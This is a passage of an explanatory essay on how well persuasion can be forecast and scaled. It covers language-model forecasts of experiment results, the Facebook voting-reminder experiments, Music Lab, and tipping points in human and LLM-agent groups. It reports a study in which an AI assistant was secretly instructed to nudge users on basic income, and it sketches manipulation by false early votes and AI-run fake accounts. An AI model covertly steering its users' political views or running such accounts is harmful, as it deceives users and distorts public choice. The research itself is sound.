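An accurate enough forecast could replace the test. If the correlation between forecasts and the messages' true effects is r, choosing the message with the best forecast gives an average gain of 1.54 × r × τ. To match the test of 500 people per message, forecasts would need a correlation of about 0.95 when the effects differ a lot. A correlation of about 0.5 would be enough when the effects differ little, but there is also less to gain then from choosing the best message.

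Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well language models predict the results of experiments. She gave them researchers' preregistered study plans, mostly for randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. She used only papers that appeared after the models' knowledge cut-off dates, so that the models could not remember the answers. On 862 results from 21 papers, the median error of GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 39 per cent lower than that of a forecast that always gave the mean effect from the other papers, and 29 per cent lower than that of the older GPT-5.1 on the same results.

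That is impressive for such varied studies, but choosing between advertisements requires finer distinctions. Even in 2018, the standard deviation of political advertisements' true effects was only about 0.03 standard deviations of the vote, smaller than GPT-6 Astra's typical error. The model could still rank the advertisements well if it overestimated or underestimated all their effects by the same amount. Researchers would have to test it on sets of similar messages to see whether it ranks them well.

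Some earlier results are harder to interpret because the answers were already public. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy, but the experiments came from well-known economics papers that could have been in the model's training data. Their system did worse on complex social subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which often come up in political persuasion.

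Another approach is to have a model answer as thousands of individual people and then compare the simulated groups. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, did this for 11 climate messages and 59,508 real participants in 62 countries. They compared three language models with ordinary regressions. Both methods were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale when predicting individual answers. But the language models were off by about 9 points on the average effects, and the regressions by about 4.

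Two forecasters who are equally poor at predicting individuals can thus differ greatly in how well they predict averages. Improving predictions of individuals may even make predictions of averages worse. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that best reproduced individual answers, the error in the average effect grew in eight of nine cases. Across countries, the two kinds of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10.

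The simulations were least accurate on behaviour. Believing in climate change and acting on it correlated at 0.11 among the real participants, but at 0.39 among one model's simulated people. The model seems to have generated responses as if people who agree with a cause will act on it. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the errors may have shrunk since. Vivalt used newer models, which forecast the effects directly without simulating anyone.

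Training on past experiments can make simulated people more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and improved its match to the answers in unseen studies by 36 per cent. Given Li and Ji's results, a closer match doesn't guarantee better forecasts of which message will work.

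In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate small groups discussing foreign policy. The simulations predicted the direction of the human result in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would do at least that well 11 per cent of the time. The human experiments were published in 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may also have included their results. In those experiments, discussion did not significantly weaken the biases under study, which suggests that small-group discussion does not necessarily make average effects unpredictable.

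A persuader can combine forecasts with tests. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 messages, and another model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with their true effects. If those effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ten messages with the best forecasts will be about 1.2 points better than average. Testing those ten on 500 people each and using the one that does best would add about 2.1 points, for a total gain of 3.3. Testing ten messages chosen at random would gain 2.2. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and 1,000 drafts by one model may differ less than advertisements made by 51 campaigns.

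## Field experiments on persuasion in ordinary life

In most of the experiments on chatbots and advertisements, researchers paid participants for their attention. Outside such experiments, a persuader has to get people's attention first, so the total effect also depends on exposure, meaning how many people encounter a message and how often. Field experiments test messages on people going about their ordinary lives, so they can measure exposure as well as persuasion.

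### Eight weeks with a quietly biased chatbot

A real experiment now closely resembles the invented chatbot that gives slightly more space to the arguments for a planned tax. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an AI assistant and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use it. About 4,400 enrolled. They could import the preferences stored by their previous assistant, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

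In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone without conditions) if the user supported it, and for it if the user opposed it. The assistant could raise the subject only when a conversation had already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences.

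The other 1,738 people used the same assistant without the secret instructions. At the end, 632 of them had one open conversation in which a chatbot challenged their view of basic income. This let the researchers compare eight weeks of hints with a conventional persuasion experiment on similar people. Everyone in the study received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

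The hints moved attitudes towards the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about 12 points. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hints would have won over about one voter in 100 and the open conversation 21 in 100. The hints' effect on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero, and their effect on the hypothetical vote was not distinguishable from zero.

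### Few openings, and little effect when they came

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to hear about it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. When the researchers tested the instructions on 100 opening messages from earlier conversations, the assistant raised basic income 23 to 30 per cent of the time. In live use, it did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Some of the earlier conversations were paid tasks, such as looking up economic data, which may have made chances to raise the subject seem more common than they were.

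The researchers responded by adding an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page. The share of the stealth group who had encountered economics rose, but only to 60 per cent by the end. The researchers had therefore forecast exposure badly, even though they controlled the assistant and had four weeks of users' conversations to study. They made up some of the shortfall by measuring exposure and changing the platform, which is a small-scale example of steering by feedback.

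The lack of openings explains only part of the weak result. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assistant argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the hints affected only people who heard such an argument, the average effect on those people was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD,

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hints were much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

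The effects may also have worn off quickly. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14 SD. This is weak evidence, because the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and people chose what to talk about and when.

The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the hints did not seem to have a greater effect on the first group. The margin of error in that comparison was about as large as the average effect, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra hints.

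### How far the conclusion reaches

Velez and colleagues conclude that paid experiments probably overstate the danger persuasive AI poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to talk about politics. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, which users and outside auditors could detect more easily.

Even with restrained hints, users in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 SD in each case. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, although the weekly payment may have kept some of them participating.

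The conclusion is convincing for a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous, but the experiment tested a very cautious one. Its instructions allowed one brief mention per conversation, and the researchers did not train the models to be persuasive. An earlier trial on the same platform used a less cautious assistant, which secretly argued that social media is good for mental health. The researchers paid users to discuss the subject with it. Compared with a balanced version, this assistant moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times as much as the hints about basic income did. Secrecy therefore doesn't prevent persuasion if people spend enough time on the subject.

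Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the researchers would expect smaller effects on a more divisive subject or in a prominent election. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 per cent. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for nearly 6 per cent. A company that wanted to shift its users' general outlook would therefore have more than ten times as many opportunities as one that cared only about elections, but its bias would show up in many more answers.

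A real operator would also push everyone in the same direction, including users who already agreed, whereas the assistant in the experiment argued against each user's existing view. The hints had a larger effect when the assistant argued for basic income (0.057 SD) than against it (0.022 SD), probably because it found more chances to bring up favourable arguments. An operator promoting a policy might have a larger effect than the experiment's average, or a smaller one if many users already support the policy and can't become much more supportive.

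Small effects can still matter when a chatbot has enough users. One in 100 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users is seven million people. Consider the earlier example of an election with five million voters and tied polls. If 30 per cent of voters used a chatbot that switched the votes of a net one in 100 of its users, it would move the margin by 0.6 points and have about a 12 per cent chance of changing the winner. This estimate is probably too high, since the real effect on votes could be zero.

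### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (December 2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have a greater total effect than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience. The American campaign advertisements of 2018 fit this argument, since the best of ten had about twice the average effect. Showing an average one to a hundred times as many people would multiply its total effect by about a hundred.

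Public health researchers had reached a similar view much earlier. Hornik (2002) argued that exposure predicts a health campaign's success better than message quality does. Several large American programmes against heart disease had inconsistent results, and he suggested that they may have failed to get their messages to people often enough.

Reach varies more than persuasiveness, but that doesn't make it cheaper to increase. An advertiser who pays per view pays roughly a hundred times as much for a hundred times the audience, while testing ten messages costs the same whatever the size of the audience. For someone who already has millions of users, doubling a message's persuasiveness is worth as much as doubling the number of users, and may be far easier. Persuasiveness can also vary more when the format changes. Among the people it reached, the open conversation about basic income had about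 five times the effect of the hints.

Messages that spread more widely may even be less persuasive. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, studied experiments that randomly showed people either a particular video advertisement or an unrelated one, then asked whether they intended to buy the product. Advertisements with more views increased that intention less. Perhaps people share videos because they are funny or shocking, and those qualities distract from the product. Whatever the reason, view counts alone can overstate a popular message's influence.

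### Getting attention without predicting it

Coppock (2025) writes in *Notes on attention* that researchers know far more about what happens after people see a message than about what makes them look at it. In one experiment he describes, conflict and clickbait headlines attracted highly engaged readers and put off less engaged ones. In two others, people who were shown more material from one side read more of it. A campaign can therefore increase exposure by publishing more, even if it doesn't know what makes a headline attractive.

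It can also buy a set number of views, limited mainly by cost. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An AI can write arguments for almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is only a quarter to a half. Simon considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them.

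The owner of a social media platform doesn't have to pay for attention, because it decides what appears at the top of each user's screen. In an experiment, Meta replaced the usual ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, and people gave both platforms much less attention. Coppock adds, however, that a platform benefits when people look at anything on it, whereas a campaign needs them to look at something in particular. A platform can also show everybody the same message, as Facebook has done on election days.

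A company whose assistant is preinstalled on phones or office computers also has the advantage of daily contact with its users, and it can add a message at almost no cost. But the experiment on basic income shows that daily contact may produce little exposure to a chosen subject. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and watch, and that most people will go on consuming little political news.

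None of these methods requires predicting how a message will spread, but all require money or control of a widely used service. A persuader with neither may have to hope that a message goes viral, and the reach of any one post is very hard to predict. The AI agent with only one rumour to work with is in that position. The company that runs the chatbot can reach its users directly, so its main problem is getting them onto the subject without annoying them.

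### A voting reminder for 61 million people

Facebook's election-day messages show how many people a platform owner can reach in a single day, and how researchers can measure influence between friends. Facebook ran an experiment on every adult user in the United States who visited the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million of them saw a reminder to vote, with a link to local polling places, a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

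In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users whose reminder showed their friends' faces than among those who saw no reminder. The reminder without the faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

The researchers then looked for spillover, the effect on friends of people who received the message. They compared friends of users who had seen the reminder with friends of users who had not, a fair comparison because Facebook had assigned the reminder at random. For each close friend who had seen the reminder with the faces, a person was 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Friends counted as close if they interacted on Facebook much more than most friends in the sample did. The average user had about ten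 close friends and 139 others, and the others had no detectable influence on whether the user voted.

The total number of extra votes then follows from averages:

extra votes = N × (δ + k × s),

where N is the number of people who receive the message, δ is its direct effect on each of them, k is the average number of close friends and s is the effect on each close friend. Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through close friends. Nobody had to predict who would talk to whom, or trace a chain from one person to the next.

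In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. This time the direct effect was 0.24 points and the effect per close friend was about 0.10 points. A stricter definition of "close friend" gave each person about five, so the bracket in the formula comes to 0.24 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.74 points. That implies about 90,000 extra votes from the people who received the message and 180,000 from their friends.

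The repeat experiment also tested the banner at the top of the page separately from the ordinary posts about friends who had voted. Only the banner had a detectable effect on close friends. The banner also had a button and a link that the posts lacked, so its position may not explain the difference.

Even with millions of participants, the estimates were imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect in 2012 ran from 0.03 to 0.44 points, or about 11,000 to 160,000 votes. Without adjusting for who had voted in 2010, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Facebook had left only about 1 per cent of users without any message, which limited the precision of the whole experiment. To measure its influence more accurately, a platform has to withhold the message from more people, which reduces that influence.

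The ratio of two extra votes among friends for every direct one doesn't mean that each new voter recruited two more, as would happen in a growing cascade with a reproduction number of 2. In 2010, about 20 per cent of the people who saw their friends' faces clicked the button. Most of them would have voted anyway, but their clicks and conversations could still remind friends to vote. Far more people therefore spread the message than were persuaded by it to vote. The polls also closed the same evening, which left little time for further spread.

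Neither reminder favoured a party, but a platform could show one only to one candidate's likely supporters. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The 340,000 extra votes of 2010 equalled 0.14 per cent of the American voting-age population. A one-sided reminder a tenth as effective in Florida would have reversed the result. Nobody could have known beforehand that Florida would be so close, so the platform would have had to show the reminder in many states.

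### When messages repeat

An advertiser or an assistant can reach the same person many times, so its total influence depends on how quickly each effect fades and whether the next effect adds to what remains. In the trial about social media, the effect of 0.17 SD fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance.

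In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of a single article or video can last at least a week. People who watched an MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up large technology companies wanted to break up, on average, 0.49 more companies from a list of nine than people who watched a cookery clip. A week later the difference was 0.23. Some other effects faded faster. The effect of two Fox News articles against breaking up the companies had almost disappeared after a week.

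If each exposure adds an effect a, and a fraction q of the accumulated effect survives until the next exposure, the total levels off at

a + aq + aq² + … = a ÷ (1 − q).

The fall from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks means about 84 per cent of the effect survived each week. At that rate, the combined effect of weekly messages would level off at about six times the effect of a single message, and that of messages every four weeks at about twice. People in the stealth group had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, so the effects had little opportunity to add up, even if they could. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

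The formula assumes that the tenth message adds as much as the first, which nobody has established. Baum and colleagues tested this by giving some people articles about legalising marijuana in two successive weeks. They had at most 148 people for each of nine combinations of articles, so their estimate was too imprecise to be of much use. The effect of two Fox News articles could have been anywhere from nearly six times the effect of one to almost five times that effect in the opposite direction. They calculated that a conclusive experiment would need an unrealistic number of people. The earlier studies they review disagree. In one, a second exposure added less than the first, and in another it added nothing.

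Repeating a message can also turn some people against it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw climate messages. People who were well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to follow each time and became more likely to support climate action, while those who were badly disposed towards it found the messages tiring and became less likely to support action. If a population had enough people in the second group, repetition could push opinions apart without changing the average. A persuader can detect this by continuing to survey both groups, but not by testing a single message.

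### Small measured effects and large totals

If effects do accumulate, short experiments could miss most of the media's influence, as the political scientist Munger argues in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*. Thousands of experiments have varied the message and the audience but kept exposure at around 15 minutes, while people spend many hours a week with television and online platforms. Munger accepts that one unit of media changes everyone's mind slightly, and concludes that researchers should put much more effort into measuring how people spend their time. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the total effect is. Multiplying a 15-minute effect by a year of viewing would assume the accumulation that Baum and colleagues could not measure.

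Experiments can also understate the total effect of persuasion because their participants have already been exposed to so much of it. Suppose voters have seen a party's slogan a hundred times before an experiment shows it to half of them once more. The experiment measures the difference between 100 and 101 exposures, which may be close to zero even if the first few exposures changed many minds. This may partly explain why advertisements in the 2020 presidential race had smaller effects than those in less prominent races.

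The comparison group may also be exposed to the influence being tested. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, almost all the friends of people who saw no voting reminder had seen it. The direct comparison accounted for only 60,000 of the estimated 340,000 extra votes, and the researchers found the rest by comparing the friends of people in each group. Neither comparison would have detected an influence that reached everyone equally, such as newspaper coverage of the reminder.

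But rival campaigns and sceptical friends may also make the total effect smaller than an experiment suggests. A small effect in an experiment on individuals is therefore compatible with a large effect on society, but is not evidence of one.

To measure a message's total effect, researchers would have to give it to some whole communities and not to others, and choose communities that have little contact with each other. A platform could do this by introducing a change city by city. The results would include the effects of persuaded friends, local arguments and rivals' replies, without anyone having to predict them. But the experiment would need many cities, because if people within a city influence one another strongly, two cities that receive the same message may have very different results by chance.

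## Experiments with parallel crowds of people and of AI agents

If two similar cities can respond very differently to the same message, the result in one of them doesn't show how much was luck. Measuring the luck requires running the same history several times. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) illustrates the problem with Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book, which then sold millions of copies. Because the book came out only once, its sales can't show whether it succeeded through luck or because it was exactly what readers wanted. Rerunning the world many times from the day of publication would show whether the book succeeded every time or only occasionally.

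Nobody can do that with a real book, but researchers can do it with a small artificial market.

### Eight histories for the same songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

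The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and each had about 700 visitors. The researchers ran the experiment twice with different people. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds.

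A song's success was its market share, meaning its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has nearly everything. Their measure of unpredictability compares worlds:

unpredictability of a song = average of |share in world j − share in world k| over all 28 pairs of worlds.

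The unpredictability of the whole market is the average unpredictability of its 48 songs. For a comparison without social influence, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group of about 1,400 people into two random halves and measured the difference between them. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) list the results in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a reanalysis of the data.

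| | Grid, random order | Column, most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, independent group | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality, average of eight worlds | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, eight worlds | 0.008 | 0.013 |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1 per cent. With songs ranked by popularity, a song's share differed between two worlds by 1.3 percentage points on average, or about 60 per cent of an average share. Ranking clearly increased inequality, since even the least unequal world in the second experiment was more unequal than any in the first. It also raised unpredictability by about half, although that increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

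Chance can explain the small differences within the independent group. If 48 equally popular songs shared 1,000 downloads purely by chance, a song's share would differ between two samples by about 0.5 percentage points. That difference would shrink with more visitors. Krumme and colleagues simulated the second experiment with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, and the unpredictability almost disappeared when people chose independently. When people could see the download counts, it fell only from 0.012 to 0.008.

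### In what sense the limit is inherent

Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent because the worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and statistically indistinguishable visitors. Any fact about the songs or the public would have been true in every world, so knowing it couldn't have helped a forecaster predict how the worlds would differ. The researchers suggest that this is why experts so often fail to pick hits, even when they know their audience well.

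The argument has a gap, because each world received different individuals in a different order. Somebody who knew every visitor's taste and time of arrival might have predicted more. No real forecaster has that information, but the limit on prediction still depends on what anyone could know beforehand, as Yan and Rahal would expect.

The result also doesn't require chaos. Krumme and colleagues reproduced it fairly closely with a version of the Pólya urn, a standard model of how small leads grow. In its simplest form, the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The urn isn't chaotic, because each new ball matters less than the one before, whereas small differences in a chaotic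 system keep growing. Nobody can usefully predict the final share before the first draw, but after a hundred draws an observer can forecast it with a typical error of at most 5 percentage points.

In Music Lab, the best songs, as judged by the independent group, never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds and found a correlation of 0.93 between the averages from the two experiments, despite the different visitors and screen layouts. Someone who could release a song in many separate markets could therefore have predicted its average rank quite well, even though its chance of winning in a particular world was very uncertain.

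That average depended on the audience. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, divided between an independent group and two worlds. Inequality was similar, but the correlation between the songs' average ranks in the two audiences was only 0.52. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight younger worlds, but fifth and sixth in the two older ones. Success also seemed more predictable with this audience. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because these visitors listened to about twice as many songs each, so good songs were less likely to be overlooked.

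### What a high download count does

When the worlds ranked songs by popularity, a visitor had almost a 50 per cent chance of listening to the top song and about a 5 per cent chance of listening to one in the middle. Krumme and colleagues found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

The older audience may have behaved differently. Those who saw the counts downloaded 19 per cent of the songs they heard, compared with 14 per cent in the independent group. The counts may have made them more willing to download a song, or may just have led them to better songs.

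If Krumme and colleagues are right, apparent popularity mainly gets people's attention, and the message still has to persuade them. This matches the earlier evidence that reach varies much more than persuasiveness.

### Supplying the early lead

A manipulator of Music Lab could put a chosen song ahead early, whereas a forecaster would have to guess which song will get ahead. If someone secretly adds nine red balls to the urn at the start, the final share of red will average 91 per cent, without anyone having to predict a draw. Adding the same nine balls after a thousand draws would raise the share by only about half a point on average. The manipulator therefore needs to know when a contest begins, which is much easier than predicting its outcome.

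People exploited herding long before the internet. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the examples of claques, groups that theatres or performers hired to applaud, and false bidders who push up auction prices.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false popularity can become real. They used the same kind of music market, with 12,207 participants, but inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time as new visitors followed the counts. But the overall ranking did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because the false counts led them to music they didn't like.

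*Leading the Herd astray* therefore supports a limited kind of manipulation. A false lead can decide between options of similar appeal, but is less effective at keeping a favourite from recovering. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives others a reason to choose it, and it may eventually take the lead. This takes time, so it offers less protection against a false lead created shortly before a deadline, such as in the last week before a vote.

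### False first votes

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested a smaller intervention on a real website where users vote comments on news stories up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments a false first vote and compared them with comments they left alone. A false up-vote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely. The advantage accumulated, and Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that these comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher.

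False down-votes had no lasting effect on the average score. Taylor explains that some users copied the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. This may be partly because the site's users tended to vote comments up anyway. The size of the positive effect depended on the topic and on whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy.

Muchnik and colleagues checked whether the false votes had merely attracted people who tend to vote positively, and found little sign of that. The same kinds of people voted, but a larger share of their votes were positive, so at least part of the effect came from people rating the comment differently.

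A manipulator could give every suitable comment an early up-vote and rely on the average effect, without forecasting how any one discussion would develop. Up-voting friendly comments would work better than down-voting hostile ones. But a higher score doesn't show that readers have changed their beliefs. A reader may up-vote a comment supporting a planned tax because it already looks popular, and still dislike the tax.

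### How large a committed minority has to be

Some behaviour is harder to change because everyone already agrees on it. In that case, a manipulator can try to add to the group a committed minority who promote an alternative and never give way.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the other pairs were doing, yet every group soon agreed on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

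The attempt failed in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent confederates, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, which in groups this small can be one person short of 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough for the attempt to succeed.

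Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change with a model in which players remember their last M encounters and choose the name that gives them the best chance of a match. With two names, that is the one that came up more often. If C is the committed share of the group and x is the share now using the new name, then the share a little later is roughly

C + (1 − C) × P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that most of a player's M remembered partners used the new name, counting a tie as half. The players' real choices fitted a memory of about 12 encounters. With M = 12 and 20 per cent committed, the new name stalls at about 21 per cent of the group, because hardly anyone meets enough committed players to change. With 25 per cent committed, it never stalls, since each convert makes the next conversion more likely. The tipping point in this formula is about 24 per cent, and Centola and colleagues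 put it at 24.3 per cent for large groups.

The outcome is as hard to predict near the tipping point as in Granovetter's riot, but easy to predict well above it, even without knowing who will convert first. As with the extra accomplices in that riot, a larger minority can replace a precise forecast. In a forum with 900 regular members, 300 extra accounts would be a quarter of the total. AI could run them cheaply, although 300 accounts all insisting on the same phrase would be easy to notice. But a quarter of a country's voters is far more than any secret campaign could recruit.

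The game also favours the minority in a way that politics may not. Players lost money whenever they failed to match, and they had no reason to care which name won. Someone who dislikes a planned tax does not lose money by saying so among its supporters. The experiment is therefore a better guide to slang, manners or hashtag use than to opinions on policy.

### What later work found about the threshold

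Centola and colleagues said that the 25 per cent threshold would not be universal, and later work supports this. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations of 1,000 people in which change came quickly when the minority was above 25 per cent and never came when it was below 19 per cent. Between those figures, the delay depended on how many members were explorers, people inclined to try something new. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reports that a larger minority is needed when people have longer memories. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 per cent as the typical range in this line of research, but adds that thresholds are sensitive to network structure.

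Estimates from outside the laboratory vary much more. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports a range from 3.5 to 40 per cent, and *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites a figure of 0.3 per cent for changes in English and Spanish usage. The lowest figures are somewhat doubtful, because historians are more likely to notice small minorities that won than the many equally small ones that failed and left fewer traces. A change in usage may also have had other causes, such as a new dictionary or a television programme.

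Experiments with AI agents show another reason why no single threshold exists. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, play a similar naming game. Some names took a larger minority to overturn than others. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case with a DeepSeek model. Three per cent of the agents could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent.

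The threshold that Flint and colleagues measured could vary considerably from run to run in small groups but settled to a stable value in large ones. In Music Lab, by contrast, more visitors barely reduced the unpredictability. A likely explanation is that Flint's agents remembered only their last three encounters, so early accidents were soon forgotten, whereas a download count preserves them permanently. A persuader judging whether a large crowd will be predictable should therefore consider how long it keeps a public record of its first choices.

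### Biases that appear only in groups

Ashery and colleagues also let agents choose names without an established convention. Each group soon agreed on one, and some names won much more often than others, even though every name earned the same reward. In some cases, the agents had a preference from the start. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly preferred "A", and the group always settled on it.

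In other cases, agents tested alone showed no preference between two names, but groups of them still favoured one. The bias appeared by an agent's third encounter, because the model treated the two names differently when it had a mixed record of successes and failures. Small differences in these responses then spread through the group.

A persuader who tested a message only on isolated individuals would miss this kind of bias. But the bias was regular enough to discover by running the group many times, so the result was unexpected because of incomplete testing, not because of a limit on prediction.

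### Persuasion in networks of AI agents

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) studied arguments about policy, in which agents have no reason to agree, unlike in a naming game. Each run placed 18 to 42 copies of one model in a network with connections taken from real Twitter networks. One agent had instructions to argue for a policy statement, and in half of the runs a second agent argued against it. The others could post, comment, repost or like over ten rounds, and after each round they answered the same seven-point question about the policy. The researchers carried out 4,400 runs, using four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 families, five networks and 55 statements.

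With one persuader, the agents' average position generally moved towards the persuader's. When two persuaders competed, the average ended much closer to the model's prior leaning, which is the answer it gave when asked about the policy with no network or persuader. Agents ended up more favourable to statements on climate and economic policy than to those on culture and social norms, a pattern that was similar in all four models. The outcome varied more with the topic and the model than with which agent was persuading or which spoke first.

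If human publics behave the same way, rival campaigns of similar strength would largely cancel out, and a forecaster would do better to study what people already think than to follow the campaigns. But the experimental design may have produced much of this result. Every agent in a run was a copy of the same model and so had the same leaning to fall back on, whereas people start from many different positions. The researchers also assigned each agent's starting position according to its place in the network, so the effects of starting position and network place are hard to separate.

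The persuaders still had an influence when they competed. Over ten rounds, an agent saw about 50 posts directly from each side. Seeing 50 posts in favour of the policy was associated with a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and seeing 50 against it with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32 the other way. Posts against the policy that arrived through other agents added at most about 0.05, so most of the influence didn't depend on agents sharing posts. These are correlations, however. In the runs with a single persuader, agents who saw more of its posts did not consistently move further, so it remains unclear how that persuader moved the group.

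Unexpectedly, only 22 to 52 per cent of agents in the densest network moved noticeably towards a lone persuader, compared with 69 to 83 per cent in the other networks. With two persuaders, the densest network had a larger share of agents moving towards the side in favour than the others did. Only one of the five networks was dense, so some other feature of it could explain these differences. Even so, a persuader can't assume that a more connected audience is easier to persuade.

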